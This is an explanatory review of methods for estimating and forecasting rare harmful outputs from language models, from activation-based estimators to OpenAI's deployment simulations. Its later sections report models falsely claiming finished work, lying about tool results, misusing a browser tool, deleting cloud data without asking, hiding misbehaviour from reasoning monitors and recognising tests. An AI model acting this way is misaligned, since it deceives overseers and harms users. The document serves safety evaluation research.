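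2. Rescale the activations so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction. Then find the direction in which the smallest change from the average would produce the target.
3. Split each input's activations into the part along this direction and the remainder.
4. Combine every first part with every remainder, giving n² artificial sets of activations, and count the share that would produce the target.

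Suppose the target requires a particular first part and a particular remainder, each found in 1 input in 10,000. If the two are independent, the target has a probability of 1 in 100 million. A sample of 65,536 inputs would contain six or seven of each and probably no input with both. Pairing every first part with every remainder gives 4.3 billion combinations, about 43 of which would produce the target. The method can fail because uncorrelated parts are not necessarily independent. If the two parts rarely take extreme values on the same input, many of the artificial combinations never occur in practice, and the estimate is too high.

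Both searches were more accurate than QLD, which was more accurate than the bell curve. The bell curve barely beat the baseline, the best single constant for all the targets. Of the two searches, the one that treats positions separately did better on the smaller models and the random walk did better on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. Wu and Hilton developed and finalised the methods on four kinds of input before testing them on the other four, where the results were similar.

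QLD did better than the bell curve, which suggests that a modest assumption about structure can help. But QLD does not describe how the network computes its activations, so the comparison did not test a full mechanistic model. The searches use the internals only to choose which inputs to try, and their estimates come from running the model on those inputs and checking which ones produce the target.

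A search fails when nobody can find an input that produces the event. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that calculates a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that gives a particular code is practically impossible, but estimating the code's probability is easy because the codes behave like random numbers. Methods such as QLD might also lead to new ways of making a model safer. Training a model to lower a search-based estimate amounts to ordinary adversarial training, in which developers find bad inputs and train on them. Training it to lower an estimate based on activations would not require finding one.

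### Zero estimates and the choice of scoring rule

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q of a true probability p with the Itakura–Saito loss:

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss depends only on the ratio of p to q, so the same multiplicative error gives the same loss however rare the output is. It is also a proper scoring rule. However, it is much higher for underestimates than for overestimates, and it is infinite for an estimate of zero.

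Because several of the methods often returned zero, Wu and Hilton adjusted all of the estimates before scoring them, replacing each estimate x with axᶜ + b. They chose a, b and c to minimise the loss for each method and kind of input, leaving out one token at a time to avoid overfitting. Fitting these values still requires the true probabilities of the other tokens, which a developer would not have.

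In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu propose a family of losses that allows an estimate of zero. In its basic form, the loss is

p^(α−2) × ∫ₚ^q (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt.

The number ε is tiny, and the loss scores an estimate of zero roughly as if it were ε. α sets how much more the loss penalizes an underestimate than an overestimate of the same size. If ε is zero, α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss, and α = 1.5 penalizes both kinds of error equally.

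| Estimate | Squared log error | Loss with α = 1.5 | Itakura–Saito loss (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times too low | 1 | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 10 times too high | 1 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 100 times too low | 4 | 16.2 | 94.4 |
| 100 times too high | 4 | 16.2 | 3.6 |

These differences can change which method ranks higher. Suppose the first method's estimates are always ten times too high, while the second's are five times too high half the time and five times too low the other half. With α = 1.5, the average loss is 3.0 for the first method and 1.4 for the second, so the second ranks higher. The Itakura–Saito loss reverses this order, with averages of 1.4 for the first and 1.6 for the second.

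### Splitting a rare event into levels

Parulekar and Liu also developed an estimator that applies the idea behind subset simulation to activations. The score for each set of activations is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, and the event happens when this score reaches zero. The algorithm starts with typical activations, then repeatedly keeps those with the highest scores and generates similar ones until the scores reach zero.

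The algorithm doesn't have to find text that produces the target, but it does need a formula for how plausible different activations are. Parulekar and Liu fitted a heavy-tailed curve to each coordinate of the rescaled activations and treated the coordinates as independent. When they used bell curves instead in tuning runs, the loss was typically about five times as high. The method is unbiased only if the formula is right. For hexadecimal inputs, some estimates were far too low because the formula had the wrong tails.

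The test of the new estimator used Wu and Hilton's models and inputs and left every method's estimates unadjusted. The searches often failed to find the rarest targets and returned zero. QLD never returned zero but tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens. The new estimator's estimates were closer to the truth on average but varied more from token to token.

With α = 1.5, the new method was more accurate than all the others, including the searches, for the one-layer and four-layer models, and it tied with QLD for the two-layer model. The searches had come first in Wu and Hilton's comparison, so their lead there may have depended partly on the adjustment for zeros. With α = 2, QLD did better than the new method because its errors were mostly in the direction that this loss penalizes lightly.

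A safety auditor who fears underestimates could reasonably prefer QLD, while a developer who has to investigate every alarm might prefer the new method. They should choose the loss before seeing the results, so that they can't pick whichever one favours their own method. QLD's bias would be difficult to correct, because a correction measured on more common tokens would probably be too small for the rarest ones, where QLD overestimates most.

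### Wide networks with random weights

Mechanistic estimation has had its clearest success with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). (Hilton's 2024 co-author was a different Wu, Gabriel.) Each layer of an MLP multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and then applies a simple function, most often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Wu and colleagues chose the weights at random, then estimated each network's average output over random inputs drawn from a bell curve.

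For a single ReLU, a formula can replace sampling. If z follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average of max(z, 0) is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this average to within about 1% by sampling would take roughly 21,000 draws.

Wu and colleagues' method, cumulant propagation, extends this kind of calculation to a whole network. Cumulants are statistics that describe the shape of a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones measure departures from a bell curve. The algorithm starts with the known cumulants of the inputs, approximates how each layer changes them, and gives the mean of the network's output without running the network on any input.

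Tracking every cumulant would be impossible, so the algorithm keeps only those up to some order K. Omitting the rest introduces bias, whereas sampling is unbiased but has high variance. In a network with n neurons per layer, the squared error from the missing cumulants shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ as n grows.

Wu and colleagues proved that sampling needs more computation than their fastest version, by a factor that grows in proportion to n, when the number of layers is fixed and the target error is small enough. The result is about the average error over many random networks in the limit of large width. It applies when the functions between layers are polynomials. ReLU is not a polynomial, but Wu and colleagues expect to be able to extend the result.

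Their experiments did use ReLU. In networks 256 neurons wide with two hidden layers (the layers between input and output), the fastest versions had a squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling did. With four hidden layers, their error was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but in the current software, minor operations that barely affect this count take up most of the running time.

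The advantage was larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of a four-layer network so that it output 1 if a number exceeded 3, and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that the number exceeds 3. They gave their method about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network would use. For probabilities around 1 in 570,000, its relative error was under 30%. Ordinary sampling would need more than six million runs to be that accurate. The method beat sampling and three other baselines down to probabilities of nearly 1 in 57 million.

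Here, a detailed mechanistic calculation clearly beats a count. The conditions were ideal, because Wu and colleagues knew every weight, had an exact formula for the inputs and chose the weights so that the neglected terms were small. They conjecture that a mechanistic method can match any other estimation method if it can also use a record of how the weights came about. If so, they point out, researchers could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play.

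### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) invited the public to improve on these algorithms. Contestants write a program that receives the weights of a random MLP and estimates its average outputs within a fixed computing budget. The organisers, ARC and AIcrowd, allow any method, including sampling, but expect the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic. They score estimates of average outputs, so the contest does not directly test estimates of rare events.

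The warm-up round used networks with eight hidden layers, and Phase 1 used 32, a depth at which cumulant propagation does poorly. The Phase 1 budget was enough to run a network about 65,000 times. In *predicting a network without running*, the entrant jamesrahenry summarised the methods that contestants had published by August 2026, before the official results. Careful sampling had beaten pure formulas. One team found that the standard formula method would have come only about fifth even if every approximate quantity in it were replaced with its true value.

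The best samplers also used the network's structure. Doubling the input to one of these networks doubles its output, so only the direction of the input needs sampling. Several teams used a set of 66,048 directions spread very evenly over a sphere. Others used little computation to identify which neurons were almost always on or off, and devoted their computing budget to the uncertain ones. Neurons that turned on for only one input in a thousand disproportionately affected later layers, and ignoring slightly too many of them doubled the error.

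jamesrahenry also measured the depth at which sampling overtakes formulas. It was about 24 layers for networks 64 neurons wide, and more than 48 for networks 1,024 wide. At the size used in Phase 1, 256 wide and 32 deep, the two approaches were almost equal. Neither is therefore better in general, even on random networks.

The contest also showed that a leaderboard can mislead. For much of Phase 1, the top scores were about a thousand times better than any published method could explain, and the organisers eventually removed two entries. Entrants could see their scores on 50 of the 100 test networks, and one calculated that a random draw would produce a set as easy as those 50 only about once in 500 times. Another entrant noted in the forum thread *Phase 1 final evaluation question* that one submission used the same amount of computation on every hidden network but varying amounts on the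 public ones, a sign that its author had tuned it to the public set.

The organisers switched to networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep for Phase 2 and set a submission deadline of 17 October 2026, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. Formulas should have the advantage at that size, based on jamesrahenry's measurements. The rules call for an out-of-sample final ranking, using new networks that no contestant has seen.

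### From single tokens to harmful behaviour

Wu and Hilton describe two main limits of their experiments. They chose each token of the input independently, which produces gibberish, whereas the words in a real query depend on one another. Their rare event was also a single token, which a developer could block. Harmful behaviour usually involves a long answer or a series of actions. A developer can still define such an event formally, for example as an answer that a second language model classifies as containing working instructions for a poison. But the estimator would then have to analyse the second model as well as every step by which the first one writes its answer.

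Random networks resemble a deployed chatbot even less, because they have no learned behaviour. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares the result to part of the base case of a proof by induction. The later steps would follow the network through training, and Hilton expects them to be much more difficult. When Wu and colleagues trained a small network using their estimates, the training worked but was slightly less efficient than the standard method, possibly because the estimates become less reliable once the weights are no longer random.

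Researchers still struggle to explain even trained networks that are tiny compared with chatbots, which have billions of parameters. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC put substantial effort into one with 432 parameters but did not fully understand it.

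*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how the finished method might work. Developers would detect structure as it forms during training, turn it into advice for a mechanistic estimator, estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and train the model to reduce that estimate. They could do this without ever having seen a failure, but they would need a description of the inputs the model will receive, and nobody has a formula for what users will ask. If the description left out a type of attack, the estimate would be too low, as it is when a test set lacks that type.

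Developers can already use a model's internals in a more limited way. Parulekar and Liu note that Angell and colleagues changed the activations of chatbots to make the altered versions they needed for importance sampling. This let them estimate how likely models with billions of parameters were to give whole harmful answers, without explaining how those models work.

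## A physics formula for when a chatbot's answers turn harmful

Physicists Neil Johnson of George Washington University and Frank Yingjie Huo, a doctoral student there, have proposed a one-line formula for predicting when a language model's output will change from acceptable to harmful. The formula is both simple and mechanistic. It has no parameters fitted to past failures, and they derived it from the arithmetic of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different places in a text.

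*Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2025) derived the formula for a single attention head and did not test it on a real language model. The journal *Patterns* published a version that included such tests on October 8, 2026. Homeland Security News Wire's *Simple Math Formula Predicts When AI Chatbots Will Go Rogue* reported that the formula gave the right outcome in 18 of 19 cases.

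### Two kinds of answer competing for attention

An attention head compares the latest piece of text with everything before it and gives more weight to the pieces that match it best. It then averages the pieces using those weights, and the average helps determine what the model writes next.

The model represents each piece of text as a vector (a list of numbers). The head measures how well two vectors match by taking their dot product, which means multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. The dot product is larger when the vectors point in similar directions and when they are longer.

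Johnson and Huo represent the user's prompt with a vector A, desirable answers with a vector B and undesirable answers with a vector D. The model's internal state is a weighted average of the vectors for the text so far, and the model next produces B or D, whichever has the larger dot product with that state. The state starts as A. If B has the larger dot product with A, the model gives a desirable answer, which joins the text and moves the state towards B.

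If D is longer than B and points in a similar direction, B can have a larger dot product with D than with itself. Each acceptable answer then adds more to D's score than to B's, which makes further acceptable answers less likely relative to D.

After n acceptable answers, the head weights the prompt in proportion to e^(A·B) and each answer in proportion to e^(B·B). The scores of B and D are therefore equal when

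(A·B − A·D) × e^(A·B) = n × (B·D − B·B) × e^(B·B).

Solving for n gives the tipping point, the number of acceptable answers before the first harmful one:

n* = (A·B − A·D) / (B·D − B·B) × e^(A·B − B·B), rounded up.

The first bracket is B's initial lead, and the second is how much each acceptable answer reduces it. The exponential adjusts for the different weights of the prompt and the answers. There are three cases:

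- **Immediate:** if A·D is larger than A·B, the first answer is harmful and n* is 0.
- **Delayed:** if A·B is larger than A·D, but B·D is larger than B·B, the model gives n* acceptable answers and then a harmful one.
- **Never:** if A·B is larger than A·D, and B·B is larger than B·D, acceptable answers reinforce themselves and the output stays acceptable.

Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations*, give an example in which A = (0.383, −0.321), B = (0.820, 0) and D = (0.866, 0.500). The dot products are A·B = 0.314, A·D = 0.171, B·B = 0.672 and B·D = 0.710, so this is a delayed case. With the weights included, the prompt gives B a lead of 0.196, and each acceptable answer reduces it by 0.074. B is still ahead after two answers, which reduce the lead by 0.148, but not after three, which reduce it by 0.222. The formula gives 2.65, which rounds up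 to 3, so the fourth answer is harmful.

The result is sensitive to small changes in the vectors. If D were 10% shorter, B·D would fall to 0.639, below B·B, and the output would never become harmful.

For a longer prompt, the left side of the equation becomes a sum over the prompt's pieces, so earlier text can make the tipping point come earlier or later. Homeland Security News Wire describes a GPT-2 experiment in which one order of questions about vaccines, hurting people and self-harm led to an undesirable answer every time, while another order led to acceptable answers. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so in the formula the order of questions can matter only because each answer becomes part of the text that precedes the next question.

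### Tests on seven language models

Two 2026 papers by Johnson and Huo report the main tests on real models. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, the preprint of the *Patterns* article, covers six small models, two versions each of OpenAI's GPT-2, EleutherAI's Pythia and Meta's OPT. The largest had 410 million parameters. *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* adds Pythia-12B, which has 12 billion.

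The researchers asked each model three loaded questions: whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people. A fourth question, about the capital of France, served as a control. For each question, they wrote six desirable phrases, such as "The Earth is round", and six undesirable ones, such as "The Earth is flat". They ran the phrases through the model and averaged the activations in its second-to-last layer to obtain B and D. To make a prediction, they let the model write one token, then averaged the activations for the prompt and that token to obtain A.

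A prediction counted as correct if it put the case in the right class, immediate or delayed, even if it gave the wrong number of acceptable answers. The formula was correct in 19 of 21 cases (three questions for each of seven models). Johnson and Huo also report 18 of 19 after leaving out two cases in which A was about equally close to B and D, so one of the omitted predictions was right and the other wrong.

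This test included the three predictions for Pythia-12B, and Johnson and Huo also followed the flat-Earth question through all 36 of the model's layers. They tracked A·D − A·B, which is positive when the state favours the undesirable answer. It was slightly negative in the first few layers, then turned positive and grew to 405 times its early size. For the control question, it grew only 25-fold. This suggests that the relevant difference between the two kinds of answer forms inside the network, and it explains why the formula uses a late layer. In the smaller models, the first layer gave wrong predictions.

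The length of the delay has been tested much less. In the preprint, Johnson and Huo calculated n* from vectors rescaled to length 1. The dot product of two such vectors is at most 1, so B·D can't exceed B·B and the delayed case can't occur. But they reported a delay of four for GPT-2's answer about vaccines. The prompt was closer to D in that case, so the figure is a ratio of two negative numbers, and by the rules above they should have predicted an immediate change. The later paper uses unscaled vectors.

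### Comparison with a plain guess

Johnson and Huo compared their 19 correct predictions with coin tosses, which would do as well about once in 9,000 tries. A fairer baseline is to always guess the more common outcome, "immediate", which would have been right in 13 of the preprint's 18 cases. The formula was right in 16 of them, but a guesser with a 13 in 18 chance of being right each time would do at least that well about 9% of the time.

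Even that calculation assumes the cases are independent, but they come from three questions put to related models. For the questions about the Earth and vaccines, the prompt was closer to D in all six smaller models. The test therefore provides little evidence that the formula can distinguish a model that will give a harmful answer from one that won't.

The way Johnson and Huo recorded outcomes is a more serious problem. They said a model's output tipped at the first token after which the text so far had at least as large a dot product with D as with B. The prediction of an immediate change uses the same comparison after the first token, so it can't be wrong, whatever the model's words mean.

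The researchers also checked the words themselves. The six smaller models produced 704 sentences, which Anthropic's Claude classified as desirable or undesirable, and its results matched those of human readers. These labels agreed with the outcomes based on activations in 16 of 18 cases. This is better evidence, but the undesirable category included off-topic and degenerate text as well as harmful text. Small models like GPT-2 often produce such text, so the check doesn't show that the formula specifically predicts harm.

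Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts*, say that the formula has "zero free parameters", and they fitted none to the outcomes, but B and D depend entirely on twelve hand-chosen phrases per question. When Johnson and Huo resampled the phrases, the 95% interval for A·D − A·B included zero for most combinations of model and question, so the data did not show which side the prompt was on. They attribute the wide intervals to having only six phrases of each kind, and report that a second set of phrases gave the same directions.

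Negation also causes errors, because "the Earth is flat" and "the Earth is not flat" share most of their words and have similar activations. Negation caused both disagreements in the check of the sentences. Nautilus' *A Recipe for Stopping AI from Going Rogue* adds that the formula works less well when several answers compete.

A later experiment avoided some of these problems, although it concerned repetition instead of harm. In *Temperature-driven inversion and nonlinear dynamics in ChatGPT-like AIs*, Johnson, Huo and Li (2026) used one set of runs of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B to find a direction in the activations that separated repetitive output from varied output. They then tested it on 140 other runs, measuring repetition by counting repeated four-word sequences in the text. The rank correlation between position along the direction and repetition was 0.93, but 0.57 among runs with the same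 setting for randomness. All the runs used the same prompt, so the experiment did not test whether the result holds for other prompts.

### Evidence from commercial chatbots

Johnson and Huo could not apply the formula directly to ChatGPT or its competitors because they had no access to those models' activations. Instead, they compared the formula's general implications with other groups' results.

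The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent 60 high-risk prompts to ChatGPT-4o 20 times each and judged 53% of the answers harmful. The share was 44% for self-harm and 66% for eating disorders. In another study, the group posed as users planning violence and gradually made its requests more explicit. Eight of ten chatbots helped in more than half of their answers, and rates across all ten ranged from 31% for Claude to 100% for Perplexity. Johnson and Huo argue that the formula accounts for features such as differences between topics and the effect of gradual escalation. But many other explanations would also predict these features, and the formula did not predict any of the percentages.

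They also examined 207,443 chatbot replies from conversations with 19 people who reported psychological harm, using data that Stanford researchers had collected and labelled. A larger share of undesirable content earlier in a conversation raised the odds that the next reply would be undesirable (odds ratio 4.7). An undesirable user message just before the reply also raised the odds (odds ratio 2.7). The length of the conversation made almost no difference.

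Johnson and Huo say this confirms a prediction they posted eleven months before the data appeared. In the main text of that earlier paper, they derive the formula for a single response and don't discuss these three comparisons. They also argue that if some conversations simply stayed on bad topics, the first two odds ratios would be about equal, but this doesn't follow. If each conversation had its own fixed rate of undesirable replies, the share over many earlier turns would be a better guide to that rate than one message, so it could easily have the larger odds ratio without any competition for attention.

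### One component as a stand-in for the network

Wei Xing, a lecturer in AI at the University of Sheffield, said in Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue* that the approach is "like explaining a whole car by studying one spark plug". Xing also objected that the formula can't represent safety training, that Johnson and Huo tested it only on old, basic models, and that the results were too weak to support their conclusions.

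Johnson replied that the models tested have the same basic design as the most advanced ones, and that some were fairly large, with billions of parameters. Only one of the seven, Pythia-12B, has more than a billion. Johnson told Nautilus that some of the journal's reviewers wanted the claims limited to small models running on phones, but maintained that the formula applies to any AI.

*Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (Huo and Johnson, 2026) answers the spark-plug objection more fully. It calls the single-head picture a massive over-simplification and derives a tipping condition for any number of layers, of which the earlier formula is a special case. The derivation still leaves out layer normalization, which rescales the activations, and the multilayer perceptrons between attention layers, both standard parts of a transformer. In a separate simulation, Johnson and Huo added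 these parts to a single layer with random weights, and the average tipping point moved from step 4 to about step 5.

That result suggests that the mechanism can still work in a more realistic layer, but random weights can't show what safety training does. Johnson and Huo say that such training changes the positions of B and D without ending the competition between them. Even if they are right, that change could matter most to a forecast. Harmful behaviour differed threefold between Claude and Perplexity, although both use attention.

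### From one conversation to a failure rate

The formula predicts which way a single conversation will go, but developers need to know how many of a million conversations will go wrong. If they applied it to a large sample of real conversations to count rare failures, most of the failures it predicted would be false alarms.

Suppose 1 in 10,000 conversations turns harmful and the formula misclassifies 10% of both harmful and harmless conversations, which is about its error rate in the 21 cases. In a million conversations, it would correctly flag 90 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag almost 100,000 others. The forecast rate of harm would be about 10%, which is 1,000 times too high. Correcting the forecast would require knowing the false-alarm rate to within a small fraction of 1 in 10,000, and that would take more labelled conversations than counting the harmful ones directly.

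The formula also does not give an elicitation probability. Johnson and Huo tested it with the models' random word choice turned off. They say this randomness matters most when the prompt is about equally close to B and D, but the formula does not convert that closeness into a probability.

A forecaster could instead treat A·D − A·B as a score, measure it in many conversations and extrapolate its tail to zero, much as other researchers have done with the scores of single tokens. This would use the proposed mechanism to choose what to measure and a simple model to estimate the rate. It would work only if the score reliably crossed zero when the text became harmful. The forecaster would have to check this against people's judgments of the chatbot's answers to new questions.

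## Forecasts of chatbot misbehaviour checked after release

Williams and colleagues forecast an unreleased model's misbehaviour by replaying real ChatGPT conversations with it, a method they call deployment simulation. This takes far more work than using the last model's rate as the forecast, so comparing both forecasts with what happened after release shows how much accuracy the extra work adds.

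### The five steps

1. Sample recent conversations with the current model at random, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies with an automated audit for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Write a fixed grading instruction for each kind of misbehaviour and count the replies that the grader marks. Their share of all replies is the forecast.
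5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

If the grader marks 50 of 200,000 simulated replies as harassment, for example, the forecast is 25 per 100,000.

The study's 1.3 million conversations date from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues simulated only one reply per conversation because simulating several had not noticeably improved the forecasts in early experiments.

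Eleven of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4 cover disallowed content, such as hate and help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 did the grading.

### Two cheaper forecasts

The previous-rate baseline for GPT-5.4 was the rate at which GPT-5.2 had misbehaved in real use. It needs no simulation or parameter fitting.

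The other rival started from OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Models fail on these much more often than in ordinary use, so Williams and colleagues had to convert the results. For each category, they fitted

log q = α log x + β,

where x is the share of chosen prompts on which a model fails and q is its failure rate in real use. They had only three earlier models from which to estimate the two parameters.

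Some of the resulting forecasts were poor. GPT-5.2 failed on 7.7% of the prompts about non-violent crime and GPT-5.4 on none, so the formula forecast a rate of 0.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4. The actual rate was 11.4, only slightly below GPT-5.2's 13.2. No model failed on any of the extremism prompts, so those prompts gave no information about differences between models. The forecast for extremism was 0.1 and the actual rate was 4.6.

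### How accurate the simulation was

Developers may only need to know whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues predicted this by comparing simulations of the new and old models. For nine categories of disallowed content, they also made predictions from chosen prompts. Rates in these categories changed 13 times by a factor of 1.5 or more across three releases. The simulations correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the chosen prompts predicted seven.

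Three of the chosen prompts' six misses were the ties on extremism, which counted as wrong. Without those three changes, the simulation got nine out of ten right and the prompts got seven. The team fixed its forecasts before seeing the outcomes for only one release, GPT-5.4, which accounted for four of the 13 changes. The simulation got all four right and the prompts got two.

Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 category-release pairs. Some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model, so any forecast that reflects this will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for using the previous rate as the forecast.

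The formal tests used the logarithmic score. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this favourable to the simulation if each category were equally likely to favour either method. Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts in March 2026, replaced them in April after improving the simulation, and corrected two mistakes after seeing the outcomes.

| Version of the analysis | Simulation against previous rate | Simulation against chosen prompts |
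|---|---|---|
| March, before release | Better in 11 of 20, p = 0.64 | Better in 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| April, outcomes still unseen | Better in 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | Better in 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| Corrected, outcomes known | Better in 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | Better in 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

No version supported the hypothesis that the simulation would beat the previous rate. Williams and colleagues do not treat the final result against the chosen prompts as confirmatory, because they corrected the prompt-based forecasts after seeing the outcomes. The March forecasts, the only ones made entirely before release, passed neither test.

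The simulation would have had a better average score than the previous rate if not for one category, in which the model stated as true something that its own reasoning indicated was false. This was the most common failure, and the logarithmic score gives the most weight to common failures. The simulation forecast 127 cases per 100,000, while GPT-5.2's rate had been 268 and the actual rate was 322. Grading errors may also have contributed, since OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with a later model, notes that the grader for this category is known to be less precise.

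The two methods were about equally accurate when measured by multiplicative error, which gives each category the same weight. The geometric mean error over the 20 categories was about 1.75 for the simulation and 1.8 for the previous rate.

### When the simulation was worth running

The simulation was more accurate than the previous rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only three of the other nine. Its best result was for lying about tools, which rose from 65 to 207 cases per 100,000, compared with a forecast of 198.

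This fits the earlier argument that simple forecasts do well when little changes. But because the categories are grouped by outcome, the baseline's error is by definition at least 1.5 in the first group and less than 1.5 in the second. This favours the simulation in the first group and the baseline in the second.

Before release, a developer can see only which changes the simulation forecasts. In eight categories, the simulated rate for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's actual rate by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulated rate was closer to GPT-5.4's actual rate in four of these categories, and GPT-5.2's rate was closer in the other four. A forecast of a large change was therefore a reason to investigate, but not reliable enough to replace the old rate.

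The results also varied between releases. The table gives the geometric mean of the errors for the nine categories of disallowed content that had chosen prompts.

| Release | Simulation | Previous rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

Many rates changed sharply with GPT-5.1, and the simulation was much better than the baseline. With GPT-5.2 it was worse, partly because it forecast 6 cases of help with violent crime per 100,000 when the actual figure was 25. Multiplying the old model's actual rate by the simulated change should cancel any constant bias in the simulation, but this barely changed the typical error over the three releases.

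Forecasts based on OpenAI's selected set of difficult prompts had a typical error of about 3 for GPT-5.4, which was larger than the error from assuming that the rate in ordinary use would not change. OpenAI built those prompts to find weaknesses, not to forecast that rate.

### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was the 21-fold underestimate mentioned earlier, which was for calculator hacking, the misuse of the browser tool that began with GPT-5.1. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a much better forecast. The forecast rate amounts to three or four cases in about 200,000 simulated replies, so chance could explain an error of about twofold, but not 21-fold.

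To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also simulated GPT-5.4 on its own users' conversations after release. Suppose A is the simulated rate on GPT-5.2's conversations, B is the simulated rate on GPT-5.4's conversations, and C is the actual rate. Then

A/C = (A/B) × (B/C).

The first factor, A/B, measures the effect of changes in what users ask. The second factor measures how far the test environment differs from the real product, because the model and the conversations are the same in both. The two factors can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other is below 1.

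The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they ran the model through different software from what serves ChatGPT's users. They have since fixed this.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes this as good news, because engineers can improve a test environment more easily than they can predict how users will change. But these releases were not a hard test of the second problem. Williams and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence that the method would work after a sudden change in a model's capabilities.

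Failure rates also vary while the same model is in use. In the median category, the rate varied more from week to week within a release than it changed between releases, although updates to the model's standing instructions may account for some of this. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from the whole period of the old model's use, but now think the most recent ones might give better forecasts. Using recent conversations might also improve the previous-rate baseline.

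OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) included forecasts from an experimental version of the simulation method, whose biases were sometimes significant. By July 2026, improvements had changed the simulation so much that OpenAI could not fairly compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's actual rates. Instead, it simulated GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations. The median error was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for deception and similar behaviour. These figures measure only the error from the simulated environment, since the conversations came from the same model's users.

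OpenAI forecast changes in the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by comparing two simulations. It expected 40% more disallowed sexual content than with GPT-5.5, about 30% fewer false claims of finished work, and no calculator hacking. It called a change significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 10% of the time, and it did not correct for testing many categories. In 20 categories with no real changes, that rule could flag about two.

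### Simulating tools for coding agents

A chatbot's reply is just text, but a coding agent may run hundreds of commands that read or change files and contact other systems, and a realistic simulation has to return plausible results for each one. Letting an unreleased model use the live systems would risk the harm the test is meant to predict, such as deleted data or leaked passwords.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model invent the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The second model could consult four sources:

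- the original session, including any failures of the tools
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of past commands and responses
- network services that it could read but not change

The researchers measured realism by showing GPT-5.4 a real session and a simulated one and asking which was real. GPT-5.4 chose the simulated session as the real one 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of these sources, and 49.5% when it had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own tasks, the simulated rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones.

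OpenAI later forecast that, when used as a coding agent, GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. Internal monitoring found an increase of similar size. This is encouraging, but the forecast was not made entirely in advance, because some tasks in the simulation came from employees' use of an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

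OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks. Graders flagged 73 serious actions by GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 by GPT-6 Astra, a reduction of 53%. With so few cases, the true reduction in flags could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

The reduction in actual misbehaviour is less certain, because the graders relied on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal misbehaviour there. Some of the measured reduction could therefore come from misbehaviour that the graders missed.

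### Whether models can tell they are being tested

A forecast will be too low if the model behaves better in tests than in use. To see how recognisable different tests are, Williams and colleagues gave complete conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. They also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how it would be graded or monitored.

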